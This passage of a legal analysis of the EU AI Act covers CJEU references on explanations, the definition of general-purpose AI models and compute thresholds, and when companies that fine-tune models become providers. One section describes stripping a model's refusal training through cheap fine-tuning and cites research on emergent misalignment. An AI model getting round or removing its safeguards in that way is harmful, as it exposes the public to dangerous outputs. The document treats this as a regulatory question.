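The reasoning in *SCHUFA* works less well for classifying the software as high-risk. That case is about what happens to a score after it is calculated, which a court can examine in hindsight. Classification under the AI Act happens before the product is sold, when a software company cannot know how strongly a judge will rely on its output years later. In the Commission's draft, the circumstances in which the judge uses a system are not decisive for its classification. Annex III also shows that lawmakers knew how to cover a supplier whose output others rely on, because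 the entry on credit scoring expressly includes systems that establish a score, but they wrote nothing similar for expert evidence.

A human check also plays a different role in the two laws. The GDPR rule applies only to solely automated decisions, so it may not cover the report if an expert really verifies and corrects the software's results. Under the AI Act, human involvement does not affect whether a use falls within Annex III. It can matter only for the exemption in Article 6(3), for instance when the system only prepares someone else's assessment. The expert's checks in *DZI* would therefore not by themselves stop the software from being high-risk.

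The *SCHUFA* reasoning is more useful for Article 86. The right to an explanation applies to a decision that "the deployer", meaning whoever uses the system under its authority, takes on the basis of the output. In *DZI* the expert uses the software and the judge decides, so, read literally, Article 86 may not require anyone to give an explanation. This closely resembles the gap the Court closed in *SCHUFA*. The Court could close this one by treating the national court as the deployer when the expert works on its instructions. The gap is smaller here, though, because a party can usually question a court's expert and ask for a second opinion, which SCHUFA's applicant could not do with a score. It is also unclear whether an insurance company can rely on Article 86, because the right protects people who consider that a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

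#### How much explanation is enough

The questions about the expert's duties include several possible standards. The expert might only have to check the result against experience, adjust the default settings to the facts, or explain the algorithm in full, including elementary calculations. EU Law Radar points out that a duty to disclose everything would make commercial software almost unusable in court, while a very light duty would let licence agreements determine how much the parties learn.

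The wording of Article 86 favours an intermediate reading, since it requires an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, not the source code. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* supports this reading. The Court also held in that case that a company invoking trade secrets must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests. But the Sofia court may have expected more from Article 86 than it provides. The article gives a right to an explanation and does not regulate which evidence a judge may use. That remains mainly a matter for national procedural law and the right to a fair trial.

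The limits of *SCHUFA* are still partly unclear. In *Universal Versand* (C-568/25), an Austrian consumer association is suing an online shop that automatically refuses some customers the option to pay later or in instalments because of their credit rating. MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach* (2025) reports that the Court must decide whether this is automated decision-making under the GDPR. Its answer may show how serious the effect on a customer has to be, a condition that also appears in Article 86 of the AI Act.

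### Can the Court interpret provisions that do not apply yet?

Both Bulgarian references reached the Court before Article 86 and the high-risk rules applied. The Sofia judges therefore asked in *DZI* whether a national court may refer questions about a regulation that is in force but not yet applicable, if its legal effects are relevant to a pending case.

Article 267 lets national courts refer questions about acts of the EU institutions, and a regulation is such an act even before its obligations apply. The obstacle is the rule against hypothetical questions, which came up in *Like Company*, because a provision that cannot govern a dispute will rarely affect its outcome. A question is not admissible merely because the answer might be useful in later cases. In *Čurilla* (C-797/24), the Court declined to rule on questions that had lost their purpose after circumstances changed, and the summary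 of the Court of Justice's *Order of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 18 November 2025* (2025) describes similar disputes before the same national court as irrelevant.

The Court has sometimes interpreted rules before they applied. In *VTB-VAB* (C-261/07, 2009), a Belgian court asked about a consumer directive shortly before the deadline for putting it into national law. The Court answered, partly because even before the deadline national judges must avoid interpretations of national law that would seriously compromise a directive's aims. The Sofia court seems to have had this duty in mind when it mentioned an "obligation not to act". But the duty developed for directives, which member states have to write into their own law, and the AI Act is a regulation that applies directly. Using it before the dates lawmakers chose could also undermine the transition period they gave companies.

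The dispute in *Planet49* (C-673/17, 2019), over a pre-ticked cookie box on a lottery website, began years before the GDPR applied. The Court still interpreted the regulation because a consumer association wanted an order against the company's future conduct, which the GDPR would govern. *DZI* appears to concern a past accident and a claim between insurers, so this reasoning is less useful there.

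#### After the 2026 amendment

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and Smith wrote in May that neither Bulgarian case could succeed on that basis yet. Two months later, the amendment postponed the high-risk rules. Article 86 arguably keeps its original date because it is in a different chapter of the Act. That would not help much, because the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk under Annex III now start only in December 2027.

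The Sofia court also asked whether the Act covers legal relationships that began before its application date but still produce effects afterwards. New EU rules normally govern the future effects of an existing situation unless lawmakers provide otherwise, as they did for high-risk systems. Under Article 111, the Act generally covers systems already on the market or in use before the high-risk rules start only if someone significantly changes their design afterwards, with separate arrangements for systems intended for public authorities. The expert's software was in use by 2025, so the Sofia court might not have to apply the high-risk rules to it even in a judgment delivered after December 2027.

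The definition of "AI system" already applies, but it can decide a case only when an applicable rule depends on it, as the bans on practices such as social scoring do. If a company denies that its scoring program "infers" anything, the Court could have reason to interpret Article 3(1) before the high-risk rules apply.

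## "General-purpose AI model"

A developer has duties under the Act's chapter on models only if its model is general-purpose. According to JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI*, the Act has no specific rules for other AI models, so their developers have few duties unless they also build the model into a regulated system. Only a general-purpose model can have "systemic risk" under the Act, so a model outside the definition is also exempt from the stricter rules, however dangerous it is. When the European Union amended Article 3 in July 2026, it rewrote the definition of "safety component" and added two definitions about company size, but did not change the definition of a general-purpose model.

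Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model is an AI model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems, meaning products that developers build on top of it. The definition applies however the provider distributes the model. It mentions large-scale self-supervised training only as an example, and it excludes models in research or development before they reach the market.

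### Where a model ends

Because the Act leaves "AI model" undefined, a court might look to other documents, but they offer little help. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. It found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms. Some of these 43 describe a model as the product of training, made up of its parameters and architecture (the way its parts connect). Others use an older sense, in which a model represents something else, as a climate model represents the climate. This sense suits large language models badly because it is unclear what they represent.

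Sun and colleagues propose that, for neural networks, the model consists only of the trained parameters and the architecture. On this view, a chatbot's content filter and hidden instructions are part of the AI system.

A court would probably treat a general-purpose AI model as separate from the systems built on it. According to *Recital 97*, the definition should set models apart from systems for legal certainty. The drafting history also supports the separation. In a paper comparing the negotiating positions, the Council of the EU explained that Parliament wanted requirements that would apply to foundation models before anyone built them into a system. Those requirements would make little sense if a model included the product around it.

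Where a model's boundary lies determines which abilities count as the model's. Suppose a company puts ten specialised networks behind one chat window. One translates, another writes code, and a small program sends each request to the right network. The product performs a wide range of tasks, but none of the networks does. If each network is a separate model, the company has a versatile system but no general-purpose model.

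The AI Office could object that developers might then avoid the model rules by dividing their models into parts. That objection is strong for networks that a developer trains together. Many large language models contain groups of parameters called "experts", and the model learns during training which experts to use for each word. The experts cannot do useful work alone, so counting them separately would be artificial. The objection is weaker for ten networks that the company trained separately and could sell separately.

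The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) take a broad view of "model". They treat a general-purpose model's life as beginning with the large training run that builds its general abilities, and whatever the provider later does to it as part of the same model. This helps with successive versions of one model but does not settle the case of the ten networks. The answer is even less certain for AI agents, which use a model to plan and carry out tasks with other software. The Commission describes its thinking on how the Act applies to agents as preliminary.

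### What each condition excludes

Most models that fall outside the definition do so because they cannot perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", but the number of tasks depends on how finely one divides them. Translation could be one task, or one task for every pair of languages. The Commission decided it could not draw up a precise list of the tasks a model must perform. A court could instead ask whether other companies would use the model for different kinds of product. That criterion does not depend on how tasks are divided, and it fits the purpose of the model rules, which is partly to inform the companies that build on a model.

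It is unclear whether "significant generality" adds anything to the condition about tasks. A model that can do many distinct things is general in the ordinary sense, so the phrase may only restate that condition. But courts usually try to give each part of a definition some effect, and the most natural extra meaning is breadth across subjects. On that reading, a chemistry model that performs twenty different chemical tasks might meet the condition about tasks but lack significant generality. Recital 97 supports an extra meaning because it mentions generality and the ability to perform many tasks as separate features. Recital 98 weakens that support because it uses the same evidence for both.

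"Competently" excludes models that attempt many tasks but do them badly. The Commission's example is a sound-effects model that can also produce speech, but whose speech becomes inconsistent over a short conversation. The Act does not specify whether to compare a model with a professional, an ordinary person or other models. Article 3(64) measures "high-impact capabilities" against the most advanced models, but Article 3(63) does not include that comparison, so "competently" probably means well enough to be useful. On that reading, a model that was competent in 2023 would not stop being general-purpose just because much better ones exist. But people's idea of a useful translation changes as translation improves, so the standard may still rise.

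The definition concerns what a model is "capable of", which may differ from what its provider advertises. Marketing a broad language model only for customer service does not take it outside the definition.

The condition about integration excludes very few models, because a model meets it if other products could use it. A model offered only through its provider's own chatbot could still qualify. The condition might exclude a controller that works with only one type of robot arm, but such a model would almost always fail the condition about tasks as well.

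### The Commission's number

Because the Commission had no list of tasks for identifying a general-purpose model, it chose a two-part "indicative criterion". A model meets it if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication) and it can generate language, as text or speech, or generate images or video from text.

The figure of 10^23 operations is based on recital 98, which refers to models with a billion parameters. According to the Commission, developers typically use roughly that much compute to train a model of that size on a large amount of data. The Commission preferred training compute to a parameter count because compute reflects both model size and the amount of training data, and developers can estimate it fairly easily. It chose language as a criterion because models use it to communicate, store knowledge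 and reason, and in its view no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. Image and video generators have a narrower range, but the Commission included them because their output is flexible.

The criterion became less strict during 2025. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission's consultation paper had proposed a threshold of 10^22 operations, and a model that met the criterion would have been presumed general-purpose unless its developer proved otherwise. The final guidelines raised the threshold to 10^23 and dropped the presumption. The Commission said it raised the threshold because its examples of smaller models came from academics and non-profits that had trained them only for research. Dropping the presumption matters more in law, because the criterion is now only an indication, which does not by itself shift the burden of proof.

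The guidelines also allow exceptions in both directions. A model that meets the criterion but "exceptionally" lacks generality or breadth is not general-purpose, and a model that misses the criterion but has both is. Most of the Commission's examples are models that meet the criterion and may still fail the definition. Each used 10^24 operations, ten times the threshold, but does only one kind of work:

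- transcribing speech
- reading text aloud
- sharpening images
- filling in missing parts of images
- composing music from written prompts
- producing sound effects

Among the Commission's examples, a model that sharpens or repairs images fits the criterion poorly because it starts from an image, whereas the criterion covers models that generate images from text. The models that play chess or simulate the weather also used 10^24 operations, but they do not meet it because they produce neither language nor images or video from text.

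The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when experience, technology or a judgment of the EU courts makes it necessary, and it may use benchmark tests in future. No revised version was known as of early December 2026.

### A calculation near the line

The guidelines accept a simple approximation for some "dense" large language models, meaning those that use all their parameters for every word instead of choosing between experts:

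training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads during training. The factor is six because each token requires about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

The annex to the guidelines applies this formula to widely used models without naming them. Its "Model A" has 3.8 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens:

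6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 operations

Model A therefore falls a quarter short of the threshold. The same model trained on 4.4 trillion tokens, about a third more data, would have reached it. Developers' estimates may be off by up to 30%, but a figure 30% higher would still be just below the threshold, at 9.8 × 10^22.

| Model in the annex | Parameters | Training operations | At least a billion parameters? | More than 10^23 operations? |
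|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (language) | 3.8 billion | 7.5 × 10^22 | Yes | No |
| B (images) | 1 billion | About 10^23 | Yes | Barely |
| C (language) | 600 million | 1.3 × 10^23 | No | Yes |
| H (language) | 1 billion | 6.5 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes |

The Commission presents its criterion as building on recital 98, but the recital's parameter figure and the Commission's compute threshold give opposite results for Models A and C. Model A has almost four times the number of parameters in the recital but falls below the compute threshold. Model C has well under a billion parameters but meets the threshold because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

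Whether Model B meets the compute threshold depends on an assumption about how fast its chips ran. The Commission multiplied 200,000 hours of chip time by the chips' top speed and assumed that they ran at 50% of it on average, which gives 1.08 × 10^23 floating-point operations. At 45%, the total would be 9.7 × 10^22, which is below the threshold.

Developers make these estimates themselves, and outsiders often lack the data to check them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from November in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, including those about compute. The letter was about the most advanced models, but the same problem arises at the 10^23 threshold.

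### A large model that does one task

A speech model that transcribes ninety languages probably falls outside the definition of a general-purpose AI model, even if its training used 10^24 operations. In ordinary language, transcribing Finnish and transcribing Thai are the same task, and the Commission describes transcription as "a narrow set of tasks", although its example does not mention how many languages the model handles. If the model has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it mainly by self-supervision, recital 98 supports including it, but a recital cannot replace the article's test. The drafting history slightly supports excluding the model, because lawmakers dropped the Council's reference to speech recognition.

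The AI Office's best argument from the usual tools of interpretation is based on purpose, since the maker of a dictation program would benefit from the developer's technical information. But any company that buys an AI component would benefit in the same way, and lawmakers chose to give the right to that information only to those who build on general-purpose models.

The result could change if the model can do more than transcribe speech. Some developers build speech recognisers by adding audio input to a general language model, which may still be able to translate, summarise and answer questions afterwards. Classification under the article depends on what the model can do, and the Commission's example excludes a transcription model only if it can do nothing else competently. Such a developer would need tests showing that the model has lost its other abilities, and showing that customers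 never use them would not be enough.

### A small model with broad skills

For a dense language model with 400 million parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, the formula gives 2.4 × 10^22 operations, about a quarter of the threshold. If the model translates, summarises, answers questions and writes simple programs competently, it is general-purpose under the wording of Article 3(63), which sets no minimum size. Recital 98 concerns larger models and does not exclude smaller ones. The drafting history also supports including the model, because Parliament's definition required training on broad data "at scale" and the adopted one does not.

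The Act's purposes conflict on small models. A company that puts a small model into a car or a phone needs reliable documentation as much as one that uses a large model. But small models often come from small developers, for whom the paperwork is a heavier burden, and the Act also aims to support innovation.

Training compute is a particularly poor guide if the developer made the small model by distillation, which means training it to imitate a larger one. Under the guidelines, the developer does not have to count the operations that went into the larger model, so the small model can have abilities that took far more compute to produce than its own figure suggests. If the same company made both models, the AI Office might argue that they are one model. The Commission mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to say where a model ends, and it uses that difficulty to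 justify its broad view of the term "model".

The developer's best argument is that its model is competent at only a few of the tasks it attempts. Test results might show this, since small models make more mistakes and lose track of long tasks sooner. The developer could also argue that it relied on the 10^23 threshold, but that argument would be weaker because the same guidelines warn that models below the threshold can be general-purpose.

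### ESM3, a model that works only with proteins

ESM3, the family of protein models, is a harder case than either of these because it does several things within one field. Qureshi and colleagues argue that it is general because it can perform many protein tasks with little retraining for each. A user can ask it to invent a protein, predict a protein's shape, find a sequence that would fold into a given shape, or label what a protein does. Proteins matter in most of biology, so the results can be used in many kinds of research software.

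Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10^24 operations to the smallest version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters, and conclude that even this version is ten times over the Commission's threshold. That figure almost certainly describes the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. With the 771 billion training tokens they report, the formula gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 operations for one pass through the data with the smallest version. Reaching their figure would take about 165 passes, compared with two or three for the largest version. The smallest version, which is the one anyone can download and the one they worry about most, probably misses the threshold for compute as well as the condition about language.

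The guidelines do not bind a court, which would apply the wording of the article itself. ESM3's tasks differ more from one another than transcription tasks in ninety languages do. Predicting a protein's shape from its sequence and finding a sequence for a given shape are opposite problems, and researchers have used separate tools for them. ESM3 has a reasonable claim to "significant generality" if the term requires only many distinct tasks, but it fails if the term requires breadth across subjects. Qureshi and colleagues note that the Act does not specify whether generality within one field is sufficient.

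Recitals 98 and 99 leave the question open. Qureshi and colleagues also cite recital 110, which mentions lower barriers to weapons development, including biological weapons, as a systemic risk. They see this as a sign that lawmakers were thinking beyond language models. However, the recital describes risks from models that are already general-purpose, and a chatbot that helps someone make a pathogen would fit it just as well. The drafting history rules out neither reading, since no version of the definition required human language.

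The strongest support for including ESM3 comes from the Act's aim of protecting health and safety. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from intention to release, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and cite other researchers who doubt that current biological tools add much to the real-world danger. Even with these doubts, the Act's aim clearly favours scrutiny of such a model.

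The definition does not depend on how dangerous a model is. Lawmakers first selected models for their generality and then imposed stricter duties on those with systemic risk. Treating danger as evidence of generality would merge the two steps. A chess program or a protein model does not become more general if someone finds a harmful use for it.

Qureshi and colleagues themselves conclude that the Act does not currently regulate ESM3 meaningfully. They suggest that the Commission could fix this by reading the definition more broadly and designating ESM3 as a model with systemic risk, preferably along with new guidelines that recognise generality within a specialised field. Lawmakers could also let the Commission designate dangerous models that are not general-purpose, or add biological models to the EU's export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A court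 that followed *Illumina* might well consider the gap a matter for lawmakers. ESM3 therefore seems somewhat more likely to fall outside the definition than inside it, though the wording would not make a contrary decision by the Commission plainly wrong. The argument for inclusion would be weaker for a model that mainly does one of ESM3's tasks, such as the original AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes.

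### Can a court accept a number that the article does not contain?

A court could not treat 10^23 operations as part of the definition, because lawmakers included a compute figure for systemic risk in Article 51(2) but not in Article 3(63). If the AI Office classified a model as general-purpose only because it exceeded the threshold and could write text, the decision would probably not survive a challenge. It would also conflict with the guidelines, which require an assessment of each case.

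A court could accept the number as evidence, and EU competition law offers a precedent. The treaty bans companies from abusing a "dominant position" but does not define the term or mention market shares. In *AKZO* (C-62/86, 1991), the Court of Justice held that a market share of 50% is evidence of dominance, save in exceptional circumstances. The Commission's guidelines similarly give a figure that normally indicates whether a model is general-purpose, and they allow exceptions.

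*Expedia* (C-226/11), decided in 2012, limits the legal effect of a threshold that comes only from the Commission. The French competition authority had fined the travel company Expedia and the state railway SNCF over a joint online travel agency. Expedia argued that their market share was below 10%, the level under which a Commission notice treated agreements between competitors as too minor to matter. The Court held that the notice did not bind national authorities and that its thresholds were only factors among others. The wording of the Commission's AI guidelines would give a developer whose model falls just under 10^23 operations no firmer protection than Expedia had from the notice.

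Compute is also weaker evidence of generality than market share is of dominance. Rivals and customers already have to deal with a company that holds half of a market, whereas training compute measures how much work went into a model. The Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy", and its link to ability changes as developers learn to train more capable models with the same compute. Sun and colleagues describe a proposal by Burden and others to test models for general abilities, including comprehension, abstraction and logical reasoning. This is closer to what the article requires, but testing would cost small developers much more than estimating compute, which takes one multiplication. A court would probably let the Commission use compute as a first filter, provided that good test results can override it.

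The condition about language is harder to defend. The Commission can trace its compute threshold to recital 98, but no recital requires a model to produce human language. If the Commission refused to examine a protein or robotics model because it does not produce language, it would add a condition to Article 3(63). The word "exceptionally" could cause a similar problem. If the AI Office demanded unusually strong proof from any developer above the threshold, it would bring back the presumption that the Commission dropped in 2025. Article 3(63) sets the same test for every model, whatever its compute or type of output.

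## "Provider" and the companies that modify a model

Under Article 3(3), the provider of a general-purpose model is a person or body that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for the model. The provider is obvious when one company trains a model and sells it, but much less so when a second company trains that model further. Both have developed something, and no article of the Act settles how much further training makes the second company a provider.

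### Model providers, system providers and deployers

Suppose a laboratory trains a language model, a software company uses it to build a tool that sorts job applications, and a supermarket chain buys the tool. The laboratory is the provider of the model. The software company is the provider of the AI system it built on that model. The supermarket is the deployer, because it uses the system in its business under its own authority. Hacker and Holweg stress in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties for general-purpose models, bind only model providers. The software company and the supermarket have to follow the rules for systems instead.

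Under Article 25, a company takes over a provider's duties if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a personnel department that uses ChatGPT to assess a few job candidates. In their view, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if staff check the results by hand. It does not become the provider of the underlying model.

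Under Article 25, a company that puts its name on a high-risk system becomes the system's provider. The Act has no equivalent rule for models, but Hacker and Holweg would apply this one by analogy. On their view, a firm called Prompt Company would become the provider of another developer's model if it offered that model to its staff as "PromptCompany-GPT". The wording of Article 3(3) conflicts with this, because a provider must also develop the model or have it developed. Lawmakers also seem to have left models out deliberately, since they wrote a rule on names for high-risk systems.

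### Does fine-tuning count as developing a model?

Fine-tuning means training an existing model on additional data, usually to specialise it. According to Recital 97, models may be "further modified or fine-tuned into new models". Sun and colleagues think this sentence, read with Article 3(3), suggests that a company that fine-tunes a model may become a provider, but they consider this uncertain.

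Under *Recital 109*, when someone modifies or fine-tunes a model, the provider's obligations "should be limited to that modification or fine-tuning". Hacker and Holweg note that this could apply only to the original provider updating its own model, or to anyone who changes a model. They prefer the second reading, partly because the original provider often does not know what others do with its model. They also argue that if only original providers had duties, an organisation could fine-tune a systemic-risk model on hate speech and nobody would have to assess the result. MLex's *How the EU’s rules on AI models will ripple down* goes further and takes the recital to cover anyone who alters a model, with duties in proportion to the change.

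*Nilsson* shows that a recital cannot create a duty, so recital 109 cannot turn every modifier into a provider. But "develops" is open to interpretation, and a court could use both recitals to conclude that it covers some modifiers, though neither recital specifies which ones.

### The one-third threshold

In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission tried to fill the gap by treating a modifier as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is that the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach this level and calls the criterion forward-looking.

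The one-third threshold applies only to companies other than the original provider, because the Commission treats the original provider's later changes as part of the same model. According to Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025), earlier working documents applied the threshold to the original provider as well.

The formula from the guidelines (6 × parameters × training tokens) shows how high the threshold is. Take a dense language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

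6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 operations

One third of the original model's training compute is 2.4 × 10^23 operations. A medical software company that retrains all the parameters on 50 billion tokens of clinical text uses 2.4 × 10^21 operations, which is 1% of the threshold. It would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to become a provider. The number of parameters is the same in both calculations and cancels out, so the test depends only on whether the modifier used more than a third as much data as the original developer.

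If a modifier does not know how much compute was used to train the original model and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead sets the threshold at one third of 10^23 operations, or one third of 10^25 if the original model has systemic risk. The example model has no systemic risk, so its threshold would be about 3.3 × 10^22 operations.

| Further training | Operations | Provider if the original figure is known? | Provider if it is unknown? |
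|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10^21 | No | No |
| 1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10^22 | No | Yes |
| 6 trillion tokens | 2.9 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes |

A company that trains on a trillion tokens is therefore a provider only if it does not know how much compute the original developer used. A company modifying a model trained with well over 10^23 operations has a good reason to find out that figure.

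### What a modifier has to do

Following recital 109, the Commission limits the duties of a company that becomes a provider by modifying a model. The company needs to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. No article contains this limit, and Article 53 requires documentation of "the model". Courts will probably still accept the limit, because a modifier can hardly describe training that another company carried out in private.

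The limit is less clear when the original model has systemic risk. The Commission presumes that the modified version also has systemic risk, and expects the modifier to notify the Commission and comply with the stricter duties. It does not mention recital 109 there. A modifier could argue that it has to assess only the risks its changes create, because the recital makes no exception for these models. The Commission could reply that nobody can evaluate the safety of a modification separately from the model it changes.

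Under recital 109, people who develop or use models for non-professional or scientific research purposes should not have to comply. The articles partly support this for hobbyists, because a model reaches the market only when someone supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity".

### Compute or change in risk?

The main argument for the compute test is legal certainty. A small company can do the calculation quickly, whereas testing a model for new risks takes expertise that many companies lack. The Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to let most developers build on existing models without excessive regulatory burden.

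The argument against a threshold based on the amount of training is that a small amount can change a model a great deal. Hacker and Holweg cite research on "emergent misalignment", in which even minimal fine-tuning makes a model behave in unexpected and harmful ways. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) adds that companies can game such thresholds by stopping just below them. A regulator could measure the change in behaviour instead. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) describe ways to do so in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, such as comparing what the model can do, or how it answers individual questions, before and after the modification.

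Hacker and Holweg propose combining the two tests. A company that modifies a model would count as a provider if it crossed the one-third threshold, or if a short structured review showed that its changes created major risks. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would normally pass the review, but using heavily biased data would not.

The word "develops" slightly favours the compute test, because it refers to making a model, not to making one more dangerous. But it doesn't specify an amount of compute, and a company that completely changes a model's behaviour using little compute has arguably developed something new.

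The main dispute is over context. Hacker and Holweg rely on Article 3(23), which defines a "substantial modification" of an AI system. The provider must not have planned for the change in its original conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements), and the change must affect the system's compliance or intended purpose, regardless of the amount of computing used. But models do not undergo that assessment, and CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the intended purpose of general-purpose AI can be hard to discern. Article 25's rule on modifications also covers only high-risk systems. A court could see that limit as a gap to fill by analogy or as a decision to leave most companies that modify models alone.

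The Act's aim of safety favours the risk test, while its aim of supporting innovation favours the compute test. A court might not have to choose, because the Commission's standard mentions systemic risk and treats compute only as an indication that the standard is met. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) also reads the guidelines as allowing other criteria. The FAQ is stricter, as it says modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed the one-third compute threshold. A court would probably accept the threshold as evidence, as with market shares in *AKZO*, and allow the AI Office to show that a smaller modification had changed the model significantly.

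The risk test is weakest where nobody has changed the model. Hacker and Holweg accept that connecting a model to a set of documents will generally not make a company a provider, but they would make an exception if the documents belonged to a nuclear oversight agency and catastrophic risks followed. The model's parameters stay the same even then, so it is hard to say that the company developed a model.

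### Removing the safeguards

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but others can undo much of that training with little compute. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model on 5 million tokens of examples that comply with such requests would take 2.4 × 10^17 operations by the formula, a millionth of the threshold.

If the original model has no systemic risk, treating the modifier as a provider would achieve little, because the modifier would mainly have to document the change and the data. If the model has systemic risk, the modifier would have to assess and reduce that risk, which in practice might mean putting the safeguards back. The Commission's standard supports treating the modifier as a provider, since losing safeguards can significantly change systemic risk even if the model's capabilities stay the same.

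On the other hand, the original provider of such a model already has to assess foreseeable risks, and it is highly foreseeable that someone will strip out the model's safeguards. The Commission justified its threshold partly by saying that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how very large modifications will change the risk, which implies that it can foresee the effects of many small ones. Similarly, in recital 12 of the 2026 amendment, which deals with "nudification" apps, the European Parliament and Council expect the provider's safeguards to take account of foreseeable circumvention that does not involve "significant technical modification". That recital concerns AI systems and a single ban, but a court could cite it as a sign that the original company should guard against easy workarounds. Both companies could be responsible, because making the modifier a provider does not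 release the original developer from its own duties.

### Many small changes, and merged models

If three unconnected companies modify a model in turn, each using 20% of the original training compute, the final version has had 60% more training than the original, but none of the three is a provider under the threshold. Orrick points out that the guidelines do not specify whether to add up successive changes by a single company, and advises companies to keep track of them. A court would probably add those up, because otherwise a company could avoid the rules by splitting one training run into several smaller ones. It would be harder to justify counting other companies' changes against the last company to modify the model, and even if a court did so, recital 109 would limit that company's duties to its own changes.

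The gap is more serious when the changes push a model past the threshold for systemic risk. A company might add 2 × 10^24 operations to a model trained with 9 × 10^24, an increase of only 22% that brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25. According to Hacker and Holweg, the Commission's consultation document made a modifier a provider if the combined total crossed 10^25 for the first time. The final guidelines do not contain that rule. However, Article 51(2), which is binding, bases its presumption on the cumulative compute used to train a model. Following *Saarland*, the AI Office could argue that the company that crossed the threshold must be the provider, because the presumption would have no practical effect if the modified version had no provider.

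Merging combines the parameters of several trained models, for example by averaging them, and needs almost no further training. The Commission wants developers to include the training compute of the merged models when they calculate the cumulative total for systemic risk. Merging three models trained with 4 × 10^24 operations each would therefore give a total of 1.2 × 10^25. Merging works best on models that descend from a common ancestor, and it is unclear whether the ancestor's training would count once or three times.

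For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, and do not specify whether this includes the compute used to train the merged-in models. The wording of Article 3(3) is clearer. The company that merges the models is the only plausible provider, because it makes a set of parameters that did not exist before and none of the original developers placed that version on the market.

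### Labels and control: lessons from data protection

EU judges have often had to decide who is responsible when several companies contribute to one digital service. Under the GDPR, most duties fall on the "controller", meaning whoever determines, alone or with others, the purposes and means of processing personal data. The Court of Justice reads the term broadly to protect people effectively, and gives actual influence more weight than formal roles.

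In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (C-210/16, 2018), a German education company ran a Facebook page and received anonymous statistics about its visitors. The Court held the company jointly responsible with Facebook for processing the visitors' data, because it helped to define the audience that Facebook analysed, even though it never saw the personal data. The next year, in *Fashion ID* (C-40/17), an online clothes shop put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook whether or not they clicked it. The Court held the shop jointly responsible for collecting and sending the data, but not for what Facebook did with them afterwards.

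*Fashion ID* closely matches recital 109, since under both a company answers for the part it controls. Similarly, when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, the Commission's guidelines treat control over the model's parameters as an important factor in deciding who modified it. A contract describing the customer as "the modifier" would therefore not be decisive.

But the definition of "controller" is about control, whereas Article 3(3) also includes a formal element, the provider's name or trademark. EU courts enforce such elements when lawmakers include them. In *Fennia* (C-264/21, 2022), a coffee machine carrying the Philips trademark caused a fire in Finland. A subsidiary had made the machine, but the product liability rules also covered any company that presented itself as the producer by putting its name on the product. The Court held that the trademark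 was enough to make Philips a producer, without Philips having to present itself as one in any other way.

Article 3(3) differs from that rule because it requires the provider to put its name on the model in addition to developing it. A modifier could try to avoid being classed as a provider by releasing a heavily retrained model under the original developer's name. A court that followed the data protection cases would probably reject this, since the modifier would control both the changes and the release.

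### A developer that excludes the EU

Suppose a US developer licenses a model to a Brazilian company, which builds it into a translation app and sells the app in France. The Commission considers the model to be on the EU market once the app is, and treats the US developer as the model's provider. If the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU, the Brazilian company becomes the provider instead.

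The data protection cases support not holding the US developer responsible. In *Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras* (C-683/21, 2023), a Lithuanian health authority had commissioned a Covid-19 app but never completed the purchase, and the app became available to the public anyway. The Court held that the authority could still be a controller if it had helped to determine why and how the app processed data, unless it had expressly objected to the release beforehand. A genuine ban on use in the EU resembles such an objection. The ban would probably carry much less weight if the developer ignored it and knowingly collected fees from French sales, although the guidelines do not address enforcement.

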